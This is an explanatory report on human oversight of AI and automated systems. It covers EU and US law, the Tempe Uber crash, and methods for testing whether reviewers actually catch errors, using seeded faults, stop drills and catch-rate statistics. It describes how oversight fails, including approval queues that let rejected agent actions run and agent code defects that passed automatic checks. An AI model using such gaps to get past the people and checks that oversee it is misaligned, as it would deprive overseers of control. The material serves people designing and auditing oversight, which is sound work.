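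Planting errors could make overseers stop trusting the system. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators awake for this reason. An organisation can avoid this by telling overseers that some errors are tests and revealing each one soon afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking people's review times is workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the data to judge performance. Overseers who know they are being timed can also leave the window open for longer without doing more checking.

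A skilled overseer isn't much use if they have stopped caring. Bainbridge called monitoring one of the worst types of job, very boring but very responsible. She knew of one automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless a manager was present.

Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive and disliked not knowing whether their corrections had any effect. The researchers changed the software so that the tutors could choose which conversations to review and share interesting ones with each other, and both changes helped. The tutors still doubted whether their work mattered, with some reason, since the lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once. The study was small and took place at one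 university, but employers can easily act on it by telling overseers what happened after each fault they reported.

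## What the law asks of human overseers and who is blamed when they fail

Rules for trading firms and nuclear plants specify an overseer's time in seconds or minutes. Most other law on human oversight is vaguer. European law requires "effective" or "meaningful" oversight, US weapons policy requires "appropriate" human judgment, and organisations have to work out what those words mean in practice.

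### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains the most detailed general rules on human oversight. They cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, marks exams or assesses people's credit. The credit category excludes software that detects financial fraud, so the rules would probably not cover the imaginary bank's payment screening, though they would cover a program that scored its loan applicants.

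Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

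The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do. The examples in the table come from an imaginary loan-scoring program.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and spot anomalies | Know that it scores self-employed people badly, and notice if refusals double in a week |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a low score makes an ordinary application look worse |
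| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "62" is a probability or a rank |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Grant a loan that the program would refuse |
| (e) | Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar | Suspend scoring and pass the applications to staff |

None of these clauses requires the system to wait for human approval. The bank could have a loan officer approve each decision, or have a supervisor monitor decisions as they go out, as long as the arrangement suits the risk. The clauses apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about any one of them.

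Laws rarely name a psychological bias, but clause (b) requires only that overseers can remain aware of it. That is weak protection, since in the experiments on warnings, telling people an AI could be wrong did not reliably stop them from following bad suggestions. Article 14 also sets no catch rate, minimum time per decision or number of overseers. A company can easily show an inspector a stop button and training slides, but showing that the people trained still think for themselves is much harder. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle such requirements. According to the same paper, Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific rules.

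The fifth paragraph of Article 14 is stricter, and is the only one that requires a human in the loop. It covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by matching faces in a station against a watchlist. (Unlocking a phone with your own face doesn't count.) The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

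As with automated reviewers, a second person adds little if both are likely to make the same mistake, for instance because they see the same blurred photograph. The official notes to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allow both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. A careful deployer would at least hide the first person's answer from the second.

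The two-person rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of these systems, so the rule may mainly protect people from private companies and other public bodies.

### Who has to do what, and from when

Article 14 does not yet apply. The rules for systems on the Act's high-risk list, including credit scoring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

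One reason for the delay was that companies lacked the standards and guidelines they needed to turn the legal wording into working procedures. Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been drafting a standard that covers human oversight. Once the EU adopts such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Until then, one of the more useful official documents is a guideline from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

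The provider's duty is mostly about the product. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it, and must explain the oversight measures in the instructions for use.

Article 26 sets out most of the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Public bodies, and banks that score people's credit, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first use and describe how human oversight will work.

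Oversight can fail even if either the provider or the deployer has done its part. A provider may supply a good override that loan officers never use because each override brings a call from a manager. Or a bank may appoint an experienced loan officer, with full authority, to oversee a program that shows her only a score. Before signing, a deployer should therefore ask the provider what the overseer will see and how long the provider expects each check to take. The deployer needs those answers to decide how many overseers to appoint.

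### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan would normally qualify.

An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision. A human who steps in after a complaint corrects a decision that has already taken effect. This is closer to what Manheim and Homewood call oversight, and the human is neither in the loop nor on it.

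An organisation might try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "confirm". Europe's data protection authorities wrote in their guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018, that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The involvement has to be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An insurer whose doctors signed denials in 1.2 seconds each, as Cigna's did, would have trouble meeting this standard.

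Courts have also looked beyond formal arrangements to what human reviewers actually did. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic.

The most important ruling came from the EU's Court of Justice on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, the agency gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

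If the court had accepted this, the applicant would have had no way to get the score explained. The bank couldn't explain it, and SCHUFA, which knew how it worked, would not have counted as having decided anything. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

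Having an employee at the end of a process doesn't take it outside Article 22 if the score effectively settles the outcome. The judgment doesn't specify how strongly the decision must depend on the score. If loan officers overrule 2 percent of scores, they may be deferring to the software, or the software may be right 98 percent of the time. A bank that wants to rely on its loan officers should keep examples of the cases they changed and the evidence they used.

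Decisions with some human involvement lose the special safeguards of Article 22 of the GDPR, but people can still ask for a copy of their data, have mistakes corrected and complain to a regulator. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) overstate this gap in *Humanwashing* when they suggest that such decisions have no GDPR protection at all.

### "Appropriate" human judgment in US weapons policy

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the latest published version of a directive that dates from 2012, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US policy does not require a human in the loop before a weapon can kill, though news reports often claim that it does.

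The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and can mean different things for different weapons, or even for different functions of one weapon. Human judgment means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy radar sites within a ten-kilometre square during the next two hours, and the drone selects its targets without further contact. Humans are out of the loop because no one approves or can stop individual strikes, but the commander has still exercised judgment over the use of force. Whether that is enough depends on how well the commander could foresee what the drone would find in the square.

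The directive is meant to make such foresight reasonable. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get the operator's input. Its controls must show trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the machine's. If the software changes, for example through machine learning, the weapon must be tested again.

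Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Weapons that only attack targets a person has selected are exempt. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as they aim at objects and not people. That exemption seems to fit guns like the C-RAM, even though the operator has half a second to veto. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

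The directive covers weapons, so software that only recommends targets may fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain from finding a target to striking it should be treated as a weapon system. This would matter for systems like Maven, where people still order each strike but software may shape most of what they know about the target.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the policy within 90 days and a review every year after that. A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary to warn that a rushed revision could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the danger if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The 90 days ran out on 3 September, but no revised directive appears to be public as of early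 December. The Pentagon has to notify Congress's defense committees within 30 days of any change, so news of a revision may well come from them.

International rules are further off. Governments meeting at the UN in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They can start drafting, but they haven't committed to a binding result. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a rulebook to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The talks work by consensus, so any country can block a text, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a significant achievement, though she accepted that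 others might view it less positively.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

All of these rules assume that a suitably placed and trained person can oversee the AI. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks this assumption makes many of them harmful. He reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022).

First, people mostly can't do what the policies require. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and bring in their own biases. Second, a rule based on this false assumption is worse than useless, because it lets an agency adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that an employee will catch its mistakes, and then blame the employee when that doesn't happen. Green, quoted by Wilson and colleagues, writes that such policies let agencies "shirk accountability for any harms that result".

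Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the proposal and approve or reject it.

The first step of the argument is too sweeping, because the experiments on approval suggest that oversight works much better in some arrangements than in others. But this variation makes Green's proposal more sensible, because an agency can't tell which kind of arrangement it has without testing it.

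The proposal has drawbacks. A small town that wants software to prioritise housing repairs can't afford a trial, though it could use evidence from another town with a similar set-up. The proposal also holds software to a stricter standard than the old procedure, which the agency never had to prove worked. If caseworkers without software wrongly refuse 15 percent of claims, and an imperfectly supervised algorithm would wrongly refuse 10 percent, a strict burden of proof keeps the worse system in place. Putting the old procedure through the same test would be fairer.

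### The charge of humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues extend the complaint about the law to the phrase "human in the loop" itself. They call it "humanwashing" when companies and commentators use the phrase to make a system sound safe, much as greenwashing makes a product sound clean. They think part of the trouble is that the phrase has two meanings. Someone "kept in the loop" by a colleague receives information and normally doesn't need to do anything, while a person in a control loop receives information and sends instructions back. A company can therefore keep a person informed and let its customers assume that the person also helps control the system.

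The EU's proposed AI liability directive, since withdrawn, did not cover some cases in which a human played a part. Wilson and colleagues point out that this exclusion gave companies a reason to say that a human was in the loop and explain no further.

They also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, and were typical where the AI was better than the person. This is a problem for anyone who adds a human to raise average accuracy. It is weaker evidence against oversight as a safeguard, because an overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she prevents one disaster.

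Wilson and colleagues want people to use the loop metaphor far less, and argue that decision systems contain no real loop. They may be right about that, but one of their own design questions is whether the machine needs an instruction before it acts or acts unless someone stops it. That is the distinction between "in" and "on" the loop when people use the terms carefully. Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on the metaphor, is to ask what effect the human has on the decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. If nobody can answer, the company is probably humanwashing.

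### The case for requiring oversight anyway

A person who has been refused a loan needs someone to argue with, because software can't take into account that the missed payments date from a month in hospital unless its designers included a field for that. An overseer who misses many errors is still useful here, because the applicant points out the error and the overseer only has to check it. Critics of routine checking can easily accept this kind of oversight.

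Rules can also make accountability easier to trace. If the law requires a named overseer, logs and a written description of the oversight measures, an investigator can start from those. Without them, the provider can blame the deployer's data while the deployer blames the provider's model. Green would reply that the blame too often ends up with the overseer, who had the least say. That is a good reason to place the duties on organisations, as the AI Act mostly does. Providers and deployers, not the employee watching the screen, face its fines for breaking these duties, which for a large company can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

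The remaining argument for human overseers is that they can notice errors nobody foresaw, while automatic limits catch only what their designers thought to describe. Australia's Robodebt scheme lacked such an overseer. From 2015, the government estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by averaging a year of tax data, and demanded money back from people whose own reports didn't match. Staff had previously investigated these mismatches by hand. Averaging made someone who worked all summer and claimed benefits in winter appear to have cheated, a mistake that a caseworker could have seen by reading the file. The scheme raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

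Robodebt also shows that oversight achieves little when overseers lack authority. Some staff objected, but senior officials went ahead anyway. If the law had only required a caseworker to approve each debt notice, caseworkers might have approved the same notices.

### The moral crumple zone

When a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this operator to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator, however, protects the technology and the company behind it.

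One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light in the control room had gone out, but this meant only that the system had sent the command to close it. They then cut back the emergency cooling. Early accounts stressed the operators' errors, but the design of the light was also an error.

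Elish argues that ideas of responsibility haven't kept up with the way control is now spread across designers, managers, software and operators, though she doesn't claim that operators are always blameless. A formal power to intervene makes the problem worse, because people can always say afterwards that the operator should have used it.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, sat behind the wheel. She was a human-on-the-loop overseer, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

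The NTSB investigation found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each change made it restart its prediction of her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The car alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

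No one could have reacted to that alert in time, since even the fastest group average in the driving studies was 0.69 seconds. The car was about 110 metres away, travelling at 44 miles an hour, when it first detected something. If it had warned her then, and she had taken the average 2.72 seconds to respond before braking hard, she would have stopped after roughly 80 metres. But a car that sounded an alarm at every first detection would do so constantly, and its operator would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

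Vasquez could have seen Herzberg without an alert. The NTSB found that Vasquez had spent much of the trip looking down and had looked up only about a second before the impact. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her mobile phone had distracted her.

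The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing the risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a car that nearly always drives well. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers seldom checked the footage. The NTSB attributed all this to an inadequate safety culture, and criticised Arizona for supervising the tests too loosely.

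The criminal case was much narrower, with charges only against Vasquez. In March 2019 a county prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

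Vasquez had a working brake pedal and a duty to watch the road, so she was partly to blame, and the case is not the purest example of a moral crumple zone. But research on vigilance made it predictable that a person alone in a car that rarely needed help would stop watching, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed. The people who made those decisions didn't have to defend them in criminal court.

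An organisation can spread responsibility more fairly by recording, before anything goes wrong, who decided how many overseers to employ, which alerts they would get and how long they would have to respond. It can also have the decision-makers sign for their decisions. Anyone who accepts a job as an overseer would benefit from asking for a copy of this record.

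## Testing whether the oversight works

An organisation can appoint competent overseers, give them a stop button and record who decided what without knowing how many errors they miss. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), calls human oversight effective only if it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". To measure that impact, the organisation first needs something to compare the outcomes with.

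### Beating the AI or matching the person

Schlicker and colleagues, who ran the heart-sound trial, suggest two possible standards. Oversight succeeds if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person alone.

An arrangement can meet one standard and fail the other. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) describe an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. The table gives the share of correct answers for two of those tasks.

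| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Better than the AI? | At least as good as the person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | No | Yes |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Yes | Yes |

People spotted far more fake hotel reviews with the AI's help than without it, but the AI would have done even better on its own. In the later blocks of the heart-sound trial, participants working with the failing AI did better than the AI alone but no better than unaided people.

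The right standard depends on what the organisation would do otherwise. An insurer that would let its software decide claims alone should compare its reviewers with the software, while a hospital that would go back to unaided doctors should compare those doctors with ones who use the software. Many organisations could do either, so they need both baselines. To get them, they can take past cases with known answers and randomly assign each to the AI alone, to people alone or to people with the AI.

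Whichever baseline it uses, the organisation should count serious errors separately, because a reviewer who lowers average accuracy may still prevent a disaster.

### What studies of people working with AI have found

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which the critics of humanwashing cite, pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It uses a measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On this measure, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better in that experiment.

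People and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better at the task (an effect size of 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (an effect size of -0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. If that is right, overseers will add less accuracy as AI systems overtake them.

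These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, and there were signs that the loss might be fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a similar pattern in an almost entirely different set of 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Experiments that gave the person and the AI different parts of the task had better results, although other differences between the experiments could explain this.

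AI agents did nearly all the work for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures it pooled may be wrong. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI alone. The other studies can show only that AI helped people. Without a score for the AI alone, neither a study nor a company's pilot can show whether people improved the AI's results.

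### Catch rate, false alarms and readiness to object

An overseer can pass a wrong output or reject a right one, so measuring only one of these errors gives little information about how well the oversight works. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs the overseer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of right outputs the overseer rejects.

Signal detection theory uses the two rates to separate sensitivity, the ability to tell right from wrong, from readiness to object, as psychologists did in the dispute over long watches. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

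d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to object | 60% | 2% | 0.25 + 2.05 = 2.3 |
| Quick to object | 80% | 7% | 0.84 + 1.48 = 2.3 |
| Better judge | 80% | 2% | 0.84 + 2.05 = 2.9 |

The reviewer who objects readily catches more errors than the one who objects reluctantly, but is no better at telling errors from correct outputs. A manager could probably get the reluctant reviewer to object as readily just by telling them to reject anything doubtful. Improving either reviewer's judgement takes training or better information. The formula becomes unreliable when false alarms are close to zero.

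### How a review can add errors

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers who are reluctant to object check them all. They catch 60 of the errors and miss 40. They also reject 198 (2 percent) of the 9,900 correct decisions. Staff then redo the 258 rejected decisions by hand.

If staff get 10 percent of those wrong, they add about 26 errors to the 40 that the reviewers missed. The total is then 66, down from 100 before the review. If they get 30 percent wrong, they add about 77, and the total rises to 117, so the review leaves the company with more errors than it had before.

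The review removes 60 errors but adds back any that staff make when they redo the 258 rejected decisions. It therefore reduces errors only if staff's error rate on those decisions is below 60 ÷ 258, or 23 percent, which is the share of rejections that were justified. The same rule applies to any review in which staff redo the rejected decisions.

A higher catch rate can therefore make things worse. The quick objectors catch 80 errors but reject 693 correct decisions, so staff have to redo 773.

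| | Slow to object | Quick to object |
|---|---|---|
| Errors missed | 40 | 20 |
| Decisions redone | 258 | 773 |
| Errors left if staff get 2% of redone decisions wrong | 45 | 35 |
| Errors left if they get 10% wrong | 66 | 97 |
| Errors left if they get 30% wrong | 117 | 252 |

Telling reviewers to be stricter helps when the redone decisions are very reliable. When 10 percent of them are wrong, the same instruction removes nearly all the benefit. The real figures may be worse than those in the table, because the cases the system got wrong are likely to be hard for people too. An organisation therefore has to check a sample of the redone decisions as well as measure the reviewers' catch rate.

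### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to place known errors among the real outputs and count how many the overseers reject.

The best errors to plant in a test of oversight are ones the system has really made. They should vary in type and difficulty, because overseers who catch every wrong total may miss every wrong name. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests AI systems that review scientific papers, but its design also works for testing people. It used one clean copy of each paper, to measure false alarms, and three altered copies. Each altered copy contained one error of each of four types, and across the three copies each type appeared in a subtle, a clear and a blatant form. Spreading the 12 errors over three copies kept them fairly rare, as they would be in a real paper.

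Some planted errors should be omissions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in research papers, and making good ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. One deleted sentence explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. To test its reviewers, an insurer could remove from a case file the letter showing that the patient had already tried the cheaper drug.

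Somebody also has to confirm that each planted error is really an error. For *Tampered ML* (2026), reviewers saw an original experiment design beside an altered one and chose the sounder of the two. After choosing, they learned what the planted flaw was and judged whether it was fair and serious. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) altered 34 scores an AI had given to teaching videos, then threw out eight because the alteration wasn't a valid error. If they had kept those eight, experts who rightly saw nothing wrong would have seemed to miss errors.

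Seeded errors should look like ordinary cases, arriving at random times, through the normal queue and in the normal format. If they all have customer numbers beginning with 99, reviewers will soon notice. In the study by Dong and colleagues, the altered scores looked just like the others. The 12 experts knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had tampered with it. Given one altered score and one correct one, their ratings would have identified the altered one 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is encouraging, but about a quarter of the scores in the comparison were altered, each by at least two points on a five-point scale, and rarer and subtler errors would be harder to spot.

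If a reviewer approves a seeded payment, the money must not leave the bank. The software can keep a list of seeded payments, hidden from reviewers, and block every payment on it whatever the reviewer decides. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also calls for blocking test actions before they have any consequence. The bank should use invented customers and test the block before planting the first payment.

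This block can hide another fault, a "reject" button that does nothing, because the bank stops every seed whether or not the button works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes set-ups that record a reviewer's rejection but still let the action run, and the author's own approval queue failed an audit for problems of this kind. The bank has to test the button separately, in a copy of the system without the block. It must also check that an action changed after approval has to be approved again.

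**Planting enough of them.** If reviewers catch a share p of n seeds, the 95 percent margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If reviewers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, the margin of error is 9.6 percentage points, so the true catch rate is probably between 50 and 70 percent. The margin is 19 points with 25 seeds and about 5 with 400. An organisation comparing two oversight arrangements needs about 360 seeds under each to have a good chance of telling a catch rate of 60 percent from one of 70. Testing reviewers on a hundred versions of one mistake also gives little evidence of how well they catch others.

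The insurer whose five reviewers check 600 decisions a day could make 12 of them (2 percent) seeds. Checking these would take 36 minutes of reviewing time a day and produce 100 results in under two weeks.

Asking reviewers how well they are doing is easier than testing them, but much less informative. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, and the instructions said those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 percent of these defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second. When they missed one, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79 percent of cases.

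### Fake weapons in airport scanners

Airports have used seeded errors for many years. Their method, threat image projection, adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button to flag a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. The fake weapon exists only on the screen, so missing it does no harm. A screener who finds a fake must look at the bag again without it, because the bag could also contain a real weapon.

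*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1.2 million fake threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system put a fake in 2.9 percent of bags. The study compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners who found more fakes also tended to find more real items, so the fakes give some indication of how well a screener detects real threats. But screeners found only 79 percent of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the fakes, so a screener who catches 90 percent of fakes probably catches less than 90 percent of real items.

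Scoring individual reviewers takes more seeds than most offices would expect. When the fakes were hard enough, each screener had to see about 100 before 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people rather than luck. Psychologists recommend at least 80 percent before a score affects someone's job, which took an average of 214 fakes. At two seeds a day, a reviewer would need about five months to see that many. The insurer can judge its team after two weeks, but it shouldn't discipline individual reviewers based on two weeks of results.

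Seeded images also become less useful over time. Over the four years, the screeners' average score rose towards 90 percent, perhaps because they had improved or had come to recognise the images. Either way, the scores became less useful for distinguishing between screeners. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when this happens. They also had no usable data on false alarms, so they could not distinguish skilled screeners from those who were just quick to press the button.

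### Bainbridge's warning about trust

Seeded errors can make operators stop trusting the software, a risk Bainbridge also saw in making a computer fail more often. If the bank's software is wrong 1 percent of the time and the bank secretly makes another 2 percent of its outputs wrong, the analyst sees about three times as many errors as the software really makes. She may sensibly start rejecting more of its good decisions.

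Revealing each seed promptly, as airports do, should limit the damage to trust. The bank should also watch the false alarm rate in the weeks after seeding begins. If it rises while the catch rate stays level, the seeds are damaging trust without improving detection.

Frequent seeded errors can also inflate the measured catch rate, because people find common targets more easily than rare ones. The measured rate applies only while seeding continues. Any improvement in checking after a single failure may also be brief. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task just before had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the result is a reason to plant a few errors every day rather than a hundred in one week each year.

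### Stop drills and alarm tests

Seeded errors are a good test for people who approve outputs one at a time. An overseer on the loop has to notice a fault and stop the system in time, so the equivalent test is a drill. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes a framework for AI in software security, recommends logging these drills and comparing the time taken to halt the system with the time before serious consequences follow.

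Suppose the bank starts sending test payments to an account it controls at 2 a.m., without warning the analyst on duty. The alarm sounds after 20 seconds, and she acknowledges it 75 seconds later. She takes another 2 minutes and 15 seconds to work out what is happening and press stop, and the last payment leaves 30 seconds after that. The intervention time is 4 minutes and 20 seconds. If the time to harm is five minutes, she passes with 40 seconds to spare.

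Timing each stage separately shows which one to fix. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* distinguishes the time to acknowledge a problem from the time to take competent control, and recommends recording what the system did during the delay. In this drill, a louder alarm might save part of the 75 seconds, but diagnosis took nearly twice as long, so a written rule to stop first and investigate afterwards would probably save more.

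Analysts should know that drills happen, but not when. The bank should hold some at night, some during a change of shift and some while another alarm is already sounding. The first drill deserves the most attention, since drivers in the takeover studies were slower the first time and analysts are likely to be out of practice when a real fault occurs. A run of successes is weak evidence that the oversight works. If analysts stop the system in time in all of ten drills, their true failure rate could still be about one in four. After 30 successes in a row, it could still be about one in ten.

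A drill on a copy of the system tests the analyst but not the stop control, which the bank can test only by stopping the real system. It can do that at a quiet hour, then check what happened to half-finished payments and how long the restart took. Someone outside the shift needs to know about each drill and be able to call it off, in case a real fault occurs at the same time. The bank should not punish anyone for stopping the system when there was no fault, or the next analyst will hesitate to stop it.

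The bank should also test every alarm it relies on with fake faults. The tests should include harmless but unusual events, such as the rush of payments on payday, because supervision "needs a signal that distinguishes a bad action from an unusual one" (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). The bank should occasionally stage a fault that no alarm covers. If nobody notices it, the bank has learned that its oversight catches only the faults its alarms cover.

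### Warning signs in the records

Drills and seeds take effort, while most organisations already have records of who approved what and when. An auditor can look through these first.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve nearly everything | The system is nearly always right | The error rate in a sample that someone else has checked again |
| Reviews last a few seconds | The cases are simple, or the reviewer read them before opening the approval screen | The catch rate for seeds among the quick reviews |
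| A reviewer never overrides the system | The reviewer has handled few cases, or gets errors fixed before they reach the log | How many errors those cases should have contained |
| A reviewer overrides the system often | The system handles that reviewer's cases badly | A second opinion on a sample of the overrides |

None of these signs is proof on its own. If the system is wrong 1 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer will approve 99 percent of cases, and so will a reviewer who reads nothing and rejects one case in a hundred at random.

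*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that if the machine makes errors and the operator never overrides it, the operator isn't reviewing. That is a fair conclusion once the operator has handled many decisions. At an error rate of 1 percent, there is a 61 percent chance that 50 decisions contain no errors, so a reviewer with no overrides may have done nothing wrong. For 500 decisions, the chance of no errors is under 1 percent.

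*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight either, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures. It also cautions against judging an appeals process by the number of appeals, because people may not know how to appeal or may fear the consequences.

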